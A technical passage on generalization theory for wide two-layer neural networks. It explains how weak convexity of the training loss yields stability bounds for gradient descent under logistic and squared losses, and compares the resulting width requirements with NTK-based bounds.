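The factor $\|\hat\Sigma\|$ replaces the squared length of the inputs and is never larger than the largest squared input length. For inputs of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ directions, it is $1/d$. With only the first layer trained, $d = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the bound on $\rho$ falls from 0.0077 to 0.000077. If all inputs point in roughly the same direction, $\|\hat\Sigma\|$ is close to 1 and the bound barely improves. The refinement also does not help SGD, which follows the loss on one example at a time.

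The term with $B_1$ appears because the layers multiply each other. The output is linear in $a_k$, so differentiating twice with respect to the output weights gives zero. But differentiating once with respect to $a_k$ and once with respect to $w_k$ leaves $\sigma'(\langle w_k, x\rangle)\,x/m^c$. These mixed entries again connect only the weights of the same neuron, so the Hessian keeps its block structure. For the tanh network with $\|\hat\Sigma\| \le 1$ and output weights of $\pm1$, training both layers raises the bound from $0.77/\sqrt m$ to $2.77/\sqrt m$. (The 2 in the formula could be a 1. The proof bounds a product of two lengths by 1, although their squares add up to 1 and the product is therefore at most $1/2$.)

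When both layers are trained, $\|a\|_\infty$ can be arbitrarily large, so no finite $\rho$ holds for all weights. Richards and Rabbat therefore bounded the curvature only at the points that gradient descent visits. With an activation between $-1$ and $1$ and a loss slope of at most 1, each step moves an output weight by at most $\eta/m^c$. After a training time of $\eta T = 100$ with $m = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1/2$, no output weight has moved by more than 1, and the curvature bound is still only 0.035.

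A larger exponent $c$ makes $\rho$ smaller, and Richards and Rabbat concluded that wider networks with stronger scaling are more stable and can train for longer. They also need to train for longer, because the gradient of the network is at most of order $m^{1/2 - c}$, so changing the output by 1 requires a distance $R$ of order at least $m^{c - 1/2}$. The departure from linearity over that distance is of order $R^2/m^c$, or $m^{c-1}$, which falls like $1/\sqrt m$ at $c = 1/2$ but does not fall with width at $c = 1$. For the tanh network with 10,000 neurons, moving from $c = 1/2$ to $c = 1$ lowers the bound on $\rho$ a hundredfold but raises the necessary distance from 1 to 100, so $\rho R^2$ increases from 0.0077 to 0.77. In their experiments, Richards and Rabbat stopped at $c = 0.65$ because the number of iterations grew with $c$.

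They also treated a restricted three-layer case, in which the first activation is linear, the middle layer of weights stays fixed, and gradient descent trains only the other two. If both hidden layers have width $m$, $\rho$ is of order $1/m^{2c - 1/2}$. This is the same as for two layers when $c = 1/2$ and smaller when $c$ is larger. At $c = 1$, for example, it is of order $1/m^{1.5}$ instead of $1/m$. Because the first activation is linear, the first two layers of weights multiply into a single matrix, so the network computes what a two-layer network computes, with a different parametrization of its hidden weights. The theorem does not cover networks with two non-linear hidden layers, where the curvature also depends on how the layers interact.

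### Who showed what

Later papers credit the finding to different people, partly because there are several findings. The method of splitting the Hessian into two parts is older than all of them. Richards and Rabbat cite studies that used random matrix theory to work out the eigenvalues of the two parts. Those studies concentrated on the overall distribution of eigenvalues, which the positive part can dominate.

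In 2020, Liu and colleagues bounded the Hessian of the network for shallow and deep architectures, and explicitly left out the loss. Combining their bound with the splitting of the loss Hessian into two parts directly gives weak convexity, but they did not state this because they were interested in linearity. In 2021, Richards and Rabbat published the bound on the negative eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, for two-layer networks and the special three-layer case, and connected it to stability. They acknowledged that recent work had similarly shown that the two parts of the Hessian differ in order of magnitude.

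Their theorem requires a loss with bounded slope, which excludes the squared loss. Later in 2021 Richards and Kuzborskij handled the squared loss by keeping its slope, which is the prediction error, in the bound. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least $-B_2\|x\|^2\,|f_w(x) - y|/\sqrt m$. Lei and colleagues use this inequality and credit it to Richards and Kuzborskij. Taheri and Thrampoulidis, who work with the logistic loss, present their stability bounds as improvements on those of Richards and Rabbat. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the three-layer bound with a linear first activation, and find the same power of the width, $m^{1/2 - 2c}$, for the squared loss.

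### Why the activation has to be smooth

The bound on $\rho$ is proportional to $B_2$, the largest second derivative of the activation. Taheri and Thrampoulidis list three common activations with finite $B_2$: the hyperbolic tangent, the GELU, and the softplus $\log(1 + e^u)$. $B_2$ is about 0.80 for the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and 0.25 for the softplus.

The ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it is undefined and all the curvature is concentrated. The function $\frac1q\log(1 + e^{qu})$ is a smooth approximation of the ReLU, with an error of at most $0.69/q$ and a second derivative of up to $q/4$. Limiting the error to at most 0.01 requires $q \approx 69$, which makes the bound on $\rho$ 69 times that of the ordinary softplus. The network would have to be about 4,800 times as wide to bring the bound back down. As $q$ goes to infinity, the function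 approaches the exact ReLU and the required width grows without limit.

A single ReLU neuron shows what goes wrong. Let the output be $\max(0, w)/\sqrt m$, with the logistic loss and the label $+1$. The loss is constant for $w < 0$ and decreases for $w > 0$, so its graph has a kink that points upwards, and adding a quadratic $\frac\rho2 w^2$ cannot make it convex. Suppose one run starts just below zero and another just above. The one below has zero gradient and does not move, while the other moves away by about $\eta/(2\sqrt m)$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 1$, the runs are about 0.005 apart after one step, even if they started a millionth apart. The expansiveness of the gradient step is therefore infinite at every width, although the jump shrinks as the network widens. Lei and colleagues named controlling the smallest eigenvalue as a key obstacle to extending their results to the ReLU.

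### Almost convex does not mean flat

A small $\rho$ limits only how sharply the loss can curve downwards. The part of the Hessian that contains $g''$ keeps its size as the network widens. On a single example with output near zero, the tanh network's logistic loss has curvature of about $0.25 \times 0.46 \approx 0.12$ along the gradient. This is 15 times the bound on $\rho$ at $m = 10{,}000$ and 150 times the bound at $m = 1{,}000{,}000$.

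This positive curvature exists in at most $n$ directions, because each of the $n$ examples contributes only one, its own $\nabla f$. A network with 3,072 input coordinates and 10,000 neurons has 30.72 million trainable weights, so with 50,000 examples, at least 30.67 million directions are perpendicular to every $\nabla f$. In those directions, all the curvature comes from the network's own Hessian. It can have either sign and is at most 0.0077 in size.

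"Almost convex" is also a statement about a limited distance. If a loss is weakly convex with constant $\rho$ and $w$ is a stationary point, then for any other weights $v$

$$L_S(w) \le L_S(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|v - w\|^2.$$

Suppose $v$ fits the training data almost perfectly and $\rho = 0.0077$. A stationary point at distance 1 from $v$ has a training loss of at most about 0.004, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad point nearby. At distance 10 the limit is 0.39. At distance 100 it is 39, which is too high to be useful, since a network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of only 0.69. The limit depends on the product of $\rho$ and the squared distance, so making the network wider helps only if the distance to a good solution does not grow too fast with the width.

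A small $\rho$ also does not guarantee a unique minimizer. Swapping two different hidden neurons that have the same output weight changes the network's weights but not its predictions, so any minimizer with two such neurons gives a second minimizer. A convex loss may also have many minimizers, but they always form a convex set, whereas the point halfway between these two need not be a minimizer. In directions where the training loss is flat, gradient descent does not bring two runs back together after the differing example has separated them, so the distance between them can keep growing throughout training.

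## The first stability bounds built on weak convexity (2021)

The expansion factor in the 2016 proof, $1 + \eta\beta$, depends on $\beta$, the largest curvature in either direction. Richards and Rabbat suspected that only downward curvature should matter, because it is all that distinguishes a non-convex loss from a convex one, so they set out to replace $\beta$ with $\rho$.

### The expansion factor $1 + \eta\rho$

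One gradient step turns the difference between two weight vectors $v$ and $w$ into $(I - \eta\bar H)(v - w)$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian along the segment between them. If the training loss is $\beta$-smooth and weakly convex with constant $\rho$, every Hessian $H$ on the segment has eigenvalues between $-\rho$ and $\beta$. So does $\bar H$, because for any unit vector $u$, $u^\top H u$ lies in that range for every $H$, and so does its average.

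The factor $|1 - \eta h|$ for a direction with curvature $h$ is largest at one of the two ends of this range, so

$$r \le \max(1 + \eta\rho,\; \eta\beta - 1).$$

For $\eta \le 2/\beta$ the second entry is at most 1, so the expansiveness is at most $1 + \eta\rho$. Steps this short don't overshoot far enough for upward curvature to push the runs apart. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the convex case, and $\rho = \beta$ gives the factor from 2016.

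Taheri and Thrampoulidis proved a version of this bound using the Hessian along the segment. Richards and Rabbat instead extended the inequality that Hardt and colleagues used for convex losses, and obtained the factor $1/\sqrt{1 - 2\eta\rho}$ when $\eta \le 3/(2\beta)$ and $2\eta\rho < 1$. At $\eta\rho = 0.001$, the two factors differ by less than two millionths.

### From one step to a whole run

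Now let two runs of gradient descent start from the same weights, on datasets that differ in one example. At any given point their gradients differ by at most $2G/n$, so the distance between the runs obeys

$$\delta_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta\rho)\,\delta_t + \frac{2\eta G}{n}.$$

Each step adds at most $2\eta G/n$, and the later steps multiply this contribution by at most $(1 + \eta\rho)^T \le e^{\eta T\rho}$. Adding up $T$ contributions and multiplying by $G$ gives

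$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2G^2\,\eta T}{n}\; e^{\eta T\rho}.$$

The fraction is the bound for convex losses, and the exponential is the extra factor due to non-convexity. For a two-layer network with scaling $1/\sqrt m$ and a smooth activation, $\rho$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$. A width of order $(\eta T)^2$ therefore keeps the exponent below 1, so the bound is at most $e$ times the convex one. With scaling $1/m^c$, a width of order $(\eta T)^{1/c}$ is enough.

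For the tanh network with the logistic loss, inputs of length at most 1 and only the first layer trained, $G \le 1$ and $\rho \le 0.77/\sqrt m$. With $\eta = 1$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the exponent $\eta T\rho$ is at most 1 at a width of about 600,000, so the growth factor for the whole run is at most $e$. The bound on the gap is then $2 \times 1{,}000/50{,}000 \times e \approx 0.11$. Summing the contributions exactly, instead of giving each the largest possible growth, lowers it to about 0.07. A bound of 0.11 is informative, since a network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69.

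Smoothness alone allows the distance between the runs to grow by a factor of about 1.251 per step, which compounds to roughly $10^{97}$. The runs cannot separate that far, since each moves by at most 1 per step and they are never more than 2,000 apart. But a bound of 2,000 on the difference in loss is also too large to be useful.

At the width in this example, a network taking the 3,072 input coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image would have 1.8 billion trainable weights for 50,000 examples. Doubling the training time would require four times the width and would still double the bound, because the convex part of the bound grows with $\eta T$ at any width.

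The objection about step sizes does not apply to this bound, since $\eta$ can stay constant throughout training. The bound also gives a stability guarantee for full gradient descent on a non-convex loss, which Hardt and colleagues could not prove. Stochastic gradient descent satisfies the same recursion on average, because the bound on $\rho$ holds for the loss on each example.

The bound does not resolve the objection about random labels, because the formula does not depend on the labels. By the same argument as for the 2016 bound, the training loss on random labels in the example above must average at least $0.69 - 0.11 = 0.58$ after 1,000 steps, so the theorem covers only runs too short for the network to memorize them.

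The argument also needs a loss with bounded slope. For the squared loss, Richards and Kuzborskij later needed a width of order $(\eta T)^5$.

### Weak convexity only at the iterates

So far, one constant $\rho$ has to hold for all weights, including those that no run reaches. When gradient descent trains both layers, no such constant exists. A single constant may also be larger than necessary for part of training, since Richards and Rabbat cite measurements by other researchers in which the Hessian's negative eigenvalues shrank in magnitude as training went on.

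The main theorem therefore makes a weaker assumption, called pointwise weak convexity. At the $t$-th iterate, the Hessian of the training loss has no eigenvalue below $-\rho_t$, where $\rho_0, \rho_1, \dots$ is a fixed sequence. The run on the modified dataset must satisfy the same condition at its own iterates.

The expansion factor, however, depends on the Hessian along the whole segment between the runs, and the new assumption covers only the ends. To bridge the gap, Richards and Rabbat assume that the Hessian changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance moved. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the segment, no eigenvalue is then below $-\rho_t - \alpha\kappa\delta_t$, and averaging over the segment gives $-\rho_t - \kappa\delta_t/2$. The recursion acquires a quadratic term:

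$$\delta_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta\rho_t)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta\kappa}{2}\,\delta_t^2 + \frac{2\eta G}{n}.$$

Such a recursion can run away, because the further apart the runs are, the faster they may separate. The quadratic term stays harmless only while the distance is small, and the distance is of order $1/n$, so the theorem needs enough data. For constant steps with $\eta\sum_t\rho_t \le 1$, an induction over the steps shows that

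$$n \ge \frac{e^2}{2}\,\kappa\, G\,(\eta T)^2$$

is sufficient, and the runs then end at most $2e^2 G\eta T/n$ apart.

For a wide tanh network with the logistic loss, $\kappa$ is about 0.1, the loss's largest third derivative, because the other contributions vanish as the network widens. With 50,000 examples, the condition holds only up to a training time of about 370, which excludes the run of 1,000 steps in the example above. That run does not need the pointwise version, since its network has a single $\rho$ for all weights.

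Richards and Rabbat's own condition on the sample size is stricter. They use steps $\eta_t = (t+1)^{-\alpha}/\ln T$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and assume that $\rho_t$ is at most about $1/T^{1-\alpha}$. The number of steps can then grow like $n^{1/(2(1-\alpha) + 1/2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means the following for 50,000 examples:

| $\alpha$ | Steps allowed | For $n = 50{,}000$ | Training time |
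|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $n^{2/3}$ | 1,400 | $n^{1/3} \approx 37$ |
| 3/4 | $n$ | 50,000 | $n^{1/4} \approx 15$ |
| 1 | $n^2$ | 2.5 billion | logarithmic |

A step size that shrinks faster allows more steps but less total training time, and $\alpha = 1$ is essentially the 2016 schedule. Within these limits, the bound on the generalization gap is of order $T^{1-\alpha}/n$, as for convex losses.

In return, the theorem covers networks in which both layers are trained. If the activation, the initial weights and each input coordinate are bounded, a width of order $(d\,\eta T)^{1/c}$ is enough. The dimension $d$ appears because the squared length of the input can grow in proportion to $d$.

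The quadratic term also limits the theorem to full gradient descent. With randomly sampled examples, the recursion for the average distance would contain the average of $\delta_t^2$, which can be much larger than the square of the average distance. Richards and Rabbat left this case to future work.

### From the gap to the test loss

For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues had no bound on the training loss that SGD reaches. Weak convexity makes one possible. Let $w^*$ minimize the test loss, let $L_S^*$ be the lowest training loss, and let $\hat w_\rho$ minimize $L_S(w) + \rho\|w - w_0\|^2$. Assume one $\rho$ for all weights and a constant step size with $\eta\beta \le 1/2$ and $2\eta\rho < 1$. For an iterate $w_I$ drawn at random from the run, Richards and Rabbat prove

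$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_I)] - L(w^*) \le \underbrace{\frac{2G^2\eta T}{n}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta T\rho}{1 - 2\eta\rho}\Big)}_{\text{generalization}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w_0 - \hat w_\rho\|^2}{2\eta T}}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{\rho\Big(\eta T\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_0) - L_S^*] + \|w_0 - w^*\|^2\Big)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

The bound is for a random iterate instead of the average of the weights because, on a non-convex loss, the average can have a higher loss than the points it averages. With these step sizes the training loss never rises, so the bound also holds for the last iterate.

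The generalization term is the stability bound with a slightly larger exponent. The optimization term is familiar from convex problems and shrinks as training continues.

The approximation term is new. It is the extra error that comes from applying a convex convergence proof to a loss that is not quite convex. The name can mislead, because "approximation error" usually means the error due to what the network cannot represent.

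That proof compares the current weights with a fixed target $u$. For a convex loss, $L_S(w_t)$ is at most $L_S(u) + \langle\nabla L_S(w_t), w_t - u\rangle$. For a weakly convex loss, the inequality can fail by up to $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w_t - u\|^2$. Summing over the run gives, for the average training loss,

$$\frac1T\sum_t L_S(w_t) \le L_S(u) + \frac{\|w_0 - u\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\rho}{2}\cdot\frac1T\sum_t\|w_t - u\|^2.$$

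The last sum depends on how far gradient descent moves the weights. Each step lowers the training loss by at least the squared length of the step divided by $2\eta$, so after $t$ steps the weights are at most $\sqrt{2\eta t\,(L_S(w_0) - L_S^*)}$ from the starting point $w_0$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $w_t$ to the target $u$ is at most the distance from $w_t$ to $w_0$ plus the distance from $w_0$ to $u$, and these two distances give the two parts of the approximation term.

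Richards and Rabbat choose $\hat w_\rho$ as the target. The penalty in its definition makes the objective convex, and they interpret the approximation term as the bias this penalty causes.

The approximation term can require far more width than the gap does. Suppose the same tanh network is trained with $n = 50{,}000$, $\eta = 1$ and $T = 224$, so that $\eta T$ is about $\sqrt n$. Training starts at zero weights, where the logistic loss is 0.69, and we assume that $w^*$ and $\hat w_\rho$ are both at distance 2 from there.

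| Width | Generalization | Optimization | Approximation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 140,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.028 |

A width of 30,000 is enough for a small gap, but the bound on the test loss is no better than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Nearly all of the approximation term comes from the distance gradient descent might travel, which here could be as much as 17.6. If gradient descent stays closer to its starting point, the bound is looser than necessary.

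In general, an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ with $\eta T = \sqrt n$ requires $\rho$ to be of order $1/n$. At $c = 1/2$, this requires a width of order $n^2$, whereas a width of order $n$ is enough to control the gap. The rate worsens if the run must also satisfy the pointwise theorem's sample-size condition. With $\alpha = 3/4$ and about $n$ steps, Richards and Rabbat get an excess risk of order $n^{-1/4}$. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, the excess risk is then 0.067 instead of 0.0045.

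### Network scaling against the size of the weights

The other part of the approximation term is $\rho\|w_0 - w^*\|^2$. If $\rho$ is of order $1/m^c$ and gradient descent starts at zero, this part vanishes as the network widens only if the norm of the best weight vector $w^*$ grows more slowly than $m^{c/2}$.

A very short weight vector is no use either. Richards and Rabbat measure a network's complexity by its total weight,

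$$\frac{1}{m^c}\sum_{k=1}^m |a_k|\,\|w_k\|.$$

For a tanh network and inputs of length at most 1, the absolute value of the output cannot exceed the total weight. If the output weights are $\pm1$, the total weight is at most $m^{1/2 - c}$ times the length of the whole weight vector. When that length grows more slowly than $m^{c - 1/2}$, the total weight tends to zero, and a wide network predicts nearly the same value for every input.

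The theorem is therefore informative only if the best weight vector is neither too short nor too long. The table leaves out constants.

| Scaling $c$ | Shortest useful length | Longest length covered | For $m = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $m^{0.25}$ | 1 to 10 |
| 0.65 | $m^{0.15}$ | $m^{0.325}$ | 4 to 20 |
| 0.75 | $m^{0.25}$ | $m^{0.375}$ | 10 to 32 |
| 1 | $m^{0.5}$ | $m^{0.5}$ | 100 to 100 |

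Both limits rise with $c$, and they meet at $c = 1$, the mean-field scaling. Richards and Rabbat concluded that stronger scaling biases gradient descent towards weights with a larger norm, and added that whether this improves the test loss will probably depend on the problem.

Part of this is rescaling, since a larger $c$ requires larger weights for the same output whether or not the loss is almost convex. Only the upper limit comes from weak convexity.

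When both layers are trained, the range disappears for every $c$. The approximation term is of order $(\|W\|^2 + \|a\|^2)/m^c$, where $W$ contains the first-layer weights and $a$ the output weights. The total weight is at most this quantity, because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The network's output is therefore small whenever the approximation term is small.

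Richards and Rabbat attributed this to the definition of weak convexity, which allows the same negative curvature in every direction. The loss has no negative curvature when only the output weights change, because the network is linear in them. They therefore replaced $\rho\|u\|^2$ in the lower bound on $u^\top\nabla^2 L_S\,u$ with a function that depends on the direction $u$ and contains no term for the output weights alone.

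With this refinement, they gave a family of weights for which the new error term is smaller than the total weight. In that family, separate groups of neurons respond to separate input directions. Among other conditions, the training time must be at most $d/9$ for inputs of length 1, or about 340 for CIFAR-10 images.

### Experiments on HIGGS, SUSY and COVTYPE

Richards and Rabbat tested the link between scaling and norm on subsets of three public classification datasets. HIGGS and SUSY contain simulated particle collisions, and COVTYPE contains map data for predicting forest cover type. They trained both layers of a two-layer network with sigmoid activation and the logistic loss, using full gradient descent with a constant step size. The first layer started at zero and the second at random normal values.

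For HIGGS and SUSY they used 1,000 training examples, 100,000 test examples and a step size of 0.1, with ten repetitions on each of two subsets. For COVTYPE they used 10,000 training examples, 40,000 test examples and a step size of 0.001, with ten repetitions on one subset. They estimated the test loss every 500 steps and stopped training once it had risen for more than five checks in a row. They varied $c$ from 0.5 to 0.65.

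On all three datasets, the norm of the first-layer weights at the end of training increased with $c$, as predicted. The test loss fell as the network became wider.

The first finding is weak evidence for the theory, because rescaling alone predicts it. At a width of 1,000, raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.65 makes the weights about 2.8 times as long for the same output. The second finding agrees with the prediction that wider networks are more stable, but wider networks can also fit the data better, and the test loss does not separate the two effects. Richards and Rabbat did not report the distance between paired runs or the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the experiments do not check how tight the factor $1 + \eta\rho$ is.

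## Squared loss and the width the bounds require (2021–2025)

Richards and Rabbat's bounds do not cover the squared loss, the usual choice when a network predicts a number instead of a class. The derivative of $\frac12(f-y)^2$ with respect to $f$ is the residual $f-y$, so the bound on $\rho$ for a single example is proportional to $|f-y|/\sqrt m$.

A large enough residual cancels the benefit of width. The output of a tanh network is a sum of $m$ terms of size up to $1/\sqrt m$, so it can reach $\sqrt m$. At such weights, the loss can have a curvature of about $-0.77$ at any width. No $\rho$ that shrinks with width holds for all weights, so a proof has to show that gradient descent avoids weights where the residual is this large.

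### Curvature that depends on the distance travelled

Richards and Kuzborskij controlled the residual through the distance that the weights move. In a tanh network with inputs of length at most 1, moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $r$. If the training loss at some point $v$ is $L_S(v)$, the average residual there is at most $\sqrt{2L_S(v)}$ in size. At distance $r$ from $v$ the training loss then satisfies

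$$\rho \le \frac{0.77}{\sqrt m}\Big(\sqrt{2L_S(v)} + r\Big).$$

Their lemma has the same form, with general constants for the activation and the inputs.

Gradient descent limits both terms in the bracket. With a step size of at most $1/(2\beta)$, about 0.28 for this network, the training loss never rises, and after $t$ steps the weights are at most $\sqrt{2\eta t\,L_S(w_0)}$ from the start. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and the network initially outputs zero, so that $L_S(w_0) = 0.5$. At a training time of $\eta t = 100$, two paired runs are each within 10 of the start. Any point between them is within 10 of one of the two runs, so the average residual at that point is at most 11. This gives $\rho \le 8.5/\sqrt m$, compared with $0.77/\sqrt m$ for the logistic loss.

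In general, $\rho$ is of order $\sqrt{\eta T/m}$. The distance between the runs grows by at most a constant factor if $\eta T\rho$ is at most about 1, which requires a width of order $(\eta T)^3$. For the logistic loss, $(\eta T)^2$ was enough.

Richards and Kuzborskij also tested for near-convexity experimentally. They trained a network with sigmoid activation on synthetic data with inputs on a sphere, using 10,000 steps of size 1, and found that the gradients almost satisfied the inner-product condition that holds for any convex loss. For a training time of 10,000, the theorem requires a width of order $10^{12}$, far more than such an experiment can use, so near-convexity probably lasts much longer than the proof guarantees.

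### A gap proportional to the training loss

The squared loss also has no finite Lipschitz constant $G$, so the proof uses on-average model stability. At each step, the proof separates the $n-1$ examples the two runs share from the one that differs. The shared examples multiply the distance between the runs by at most $1 + \eta\rho$. The differing example adds at most $\eta/n$ times the lengths of its gradients. In the tanh network, the squared length of a gradient is at most twice the loss on that example.

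The definition of stability involves squared distances, so the two parts have to be combined with the inequality

$$(a+b)^2 \le \Big(1 + \frac1t\Big)a^2 + (1+t)\,b^2.$$

Over $t$ steps the factor $1 + 1/t$ compounds to at most $e$. Adding up the contributions and averaging over the choice of the differing example gives, up to constants,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - w_T^{(i)}\|^2 \lesssim \frac{\eta^2T}{n^2}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_t)],$$

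where $w_T^{(i)}$ comes from the run on the dataset with example $i$ replaced. Lei and Ying's lemma from 2020 turns this into a bound on the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w_T) - L_S(w_T)\big] \lesssim \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\cdot\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_t)].$$

The last factor is the average training loss along the path. It falls quickly when the labels are easy to fit and slowly when they are random, so this bound, unlike uniform stability, can differ between the two cases.

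### Why a bound on the test loss needs more width

To bound the test loss, the proof must also show that the training loss becomes small. Like Richards and Rabbat's proof, it compares gradient descent with fixed target weights $u$, at the cost of an error of order $\rho\,\|w_t - u\|^2$. Here $\rho$ itself grows with the distance, so the error is of order $\|w_t - u\|^3/\sqrt m$. Richards and Kuzborskij obtain

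$$\frac1T\sum_t L_S(w_t) \le \min_u\Big\{L_S(u) + \frac{\|u - w_0\|^2}{\eta T} + \frac{b\,\|u-w_0\|^3}{\sqrt m}\Big\} + \frac{b\,C_0\,(\eta T)^{3/2}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $C_0$ bounds the initial loss. In the tanh example $b \approx 1.15$ and $C_0 = 0.5$.

The final term comes from the cube of the distance gradient descent might travel. Keeping it below about $1/(\eta T)$, the usual optimization error for a convex loss, requires a width of order $(\eta T)^5$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta T = \sqrt n = 100$, the stated requirements, ignoring constants, are $10^6$ neurons for the generalization gap and $10^{10}$ for the test loss. The final term is 0.58 at $10^6$ neurons, more than the initial training loss, and 0.006 at $10^{10}$.

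### The oracle bound

At a width of order $(\eta T)^5$, the right-hand side reduces to a quantity that Richards and Kuzborskij call the oracle:

$$\Delta = \min_u\Big\{L_S(u) + O\Big(\frac{\|u - w_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big)\Big\}.$$

In statistics, an oracle inequality compares an algorithm with the best choice that someone with full information could make. Here the choice is a set of weights, and the best set fits the data well and is close to the starting point.

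Suppose the starting weights have a training loss of 0.5, some weights at distance 2 have a loss of 0.05, and others at distance 10 fit the data exactly. If the hidden constant is 1 and $\eta T = 100$, adding the distance penalty to the loss gives 0.5, 0.09 and 1 for the three choices, so the oracle is at most 0.09. At $\eta T = 10{,}000$ the totals are 0.5, 0.0504 and 0.01, and the exact fit has the smallest total because longer training reduces the penalty on distance.

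Combining the two bounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)] \le \Big(1 + C\,\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

If some network at distance $R$ from the start fits the training data exactly, $\Delta$ is at most of order $R^2/(\eta T)$. The gap is then of order $R^2/n$ for any training time up to $n$, because the training time cancels, and the test loss is of order $R^2/(\eta T)$. A user can accept a higher bound on the test loss in return for a narrower network. For $n = 10{,}000$:

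| Training time | Width required | Test loss, as a multiple of $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{1/5} \approx 6$ | $10^4$ | 0.16 |
| $n^{1/2} = 100$ | $10^{10}$ | 0.01 |
| $n = 10{,}000$ | $10^{20}$ | 0.0001 |

The bound holds for any starting weights, whereas NTK proofs need random ones.

### Recovering the kernel bound

The oracle contains an earlier result as a special case. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent on the squared loss for a very wide ReLU network that starts from small random weights. For inputs of length 1, they define a matrix $H$ with entries

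$$H_{ij} = \frac{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle\,\big(\pi - \arccos\langle x_i, x_j\rangle\big)}{2\pi},$$

which is the infinite-width NTK evaluated on the training inputs. With $y$ the vector of labels, they prove that the trained network's test error, under any loss with slope at most 1, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}.$$

For two training points with inner product 0.9, $H$ has entries 0.5 on the diagonal and about 0.385 off it. Then $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is about 2.3 if both labels are $+1$, but about 17 if one is $+1$ and the other $-1$, because the network has to separate two nearly identical inputs. Arora and colleagues also show that gradient descent fits the points more slowly when their labels differ.

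For random $\pm1$ labels on $n$ points, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ averages at least $2n$, since the diagonal entries of $H$ all equal $\frac12$. The bound is then around 2 or more, while a network that always outputs zero has an average absolute error of 1. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that this measure clearly separates true labels from random ones. It depends only on the training data, so one can compute it before training.

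The proof of this result builds on a convergence theorem that requires at least order $n^6/\lambda^4$ neurons, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ and is at most $\frac12$. For 10,000 examples, that is more than $10^{25}$ neurons.

Richards and Kuzborskij reach the same quantity by choosing $u$ to be the point closest to $w_0$ at which the linear approximation of the network around $w_0$ fits every label. Its squared distance from $w_0$ is about $y^\top H^{-1}y$, with $H$ now the kernel matrix for their activation. Inserting this $u$ into the oracle with $\eta T = n$ bounds the expected squared loss by a multiple of $y^\top H^{-1}y/n$, up to logarithms. The average absolute error is at most the square root of twice the squared loss, so the resulting bound has the same form as Arora and colleagues'. Arora and colleagues had to show that gradient descent on the network stays close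 to gradient descent on the kernel problem at every step, whereas the oracle needs only one comparison point.

Richards and Kuzborskij's version needs a smooth activation, holds on average over training sets instead of with high probability, and requires a width of order $n^5$ when $\eta T = n$.

They call their bound tighter because the minimum over all weights is never larger than the value at one particular choice. The advantage may be slight at the widths they require. With $\eta T = 100$, gradient descent moves the weights a distance of at most 10, and within that distance a tanh network with $m = 10^{10}$ differs from its linear approximation by at most 0.0004. The proof does not use the NTK, but the networks it covers are almost exactly linear in their weights throughout the region that training can reach.

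### Early stopping under label noise

Real labels often contain errors that no predictor can anticipate. Let $L^*$ be the lowest possible test loss, which noise keeps above zero, and assume that some weights $w^*$ of the network reach it. The oracle can use $w^*$ as its comparison point. Since $w^*$ does not depend on the training sample, its expected training loss is $L^*$. With $\eta T = n^\alpha$ and $R = \|w^* - w_0\|$, this gives

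$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)] \le \Big(1 + \frac{C}{n^{1-\alpha}}\Big)\Big(L^* + O\Big(\frac{R^2}{n^\alpha}\Big)\Big).$$

For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side tends to $L^*$ as $n$ grows. Statisticians call a method with this property consistent.

Longer training increases the first factor and decreases the second. With $n = 10{,}000$, $L^* = 0.1$, and $R$ and the constants set to 1, stopping at $\eta T = 10$ gives a bound of 0.20 because the network has not learned enough. The bound falls to 0.11 at $\eta T = 100$, then rises to 0.20 at $\eta T = 10{,}000$ because the first factor has doubled the contribution of the noise.

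The kernel bound lacks this protection because it applies to a network that has fitted every label, including the noise. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds at least $2n\sigma^2$ to $y^\top H^{-1}y$ on average, so the bound does not fall much below $2\sigma$ no matter how much data there is. Other NTK work handles noise by adding a penalty on the weights.

The oracle bound covers a network of width $m$ only up to a training time of order $m^{1/5}$, so the width requirement acts as a stopping rule. Richards and Kuzborskij point out that this helps when the labels are noisy but is a limitation when they are clean and one would like to train indefinitely on a fixed dataset. Consistency also requires $R$ to stay bounded as the dataset grows, even though the width grows with it.

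### Tighter estimates of the same distances

Lei and colleagues reduced the width for the test loss from $(\eta T)^5$ to $(\eta T)^3$ by estimating two distances more carefully.

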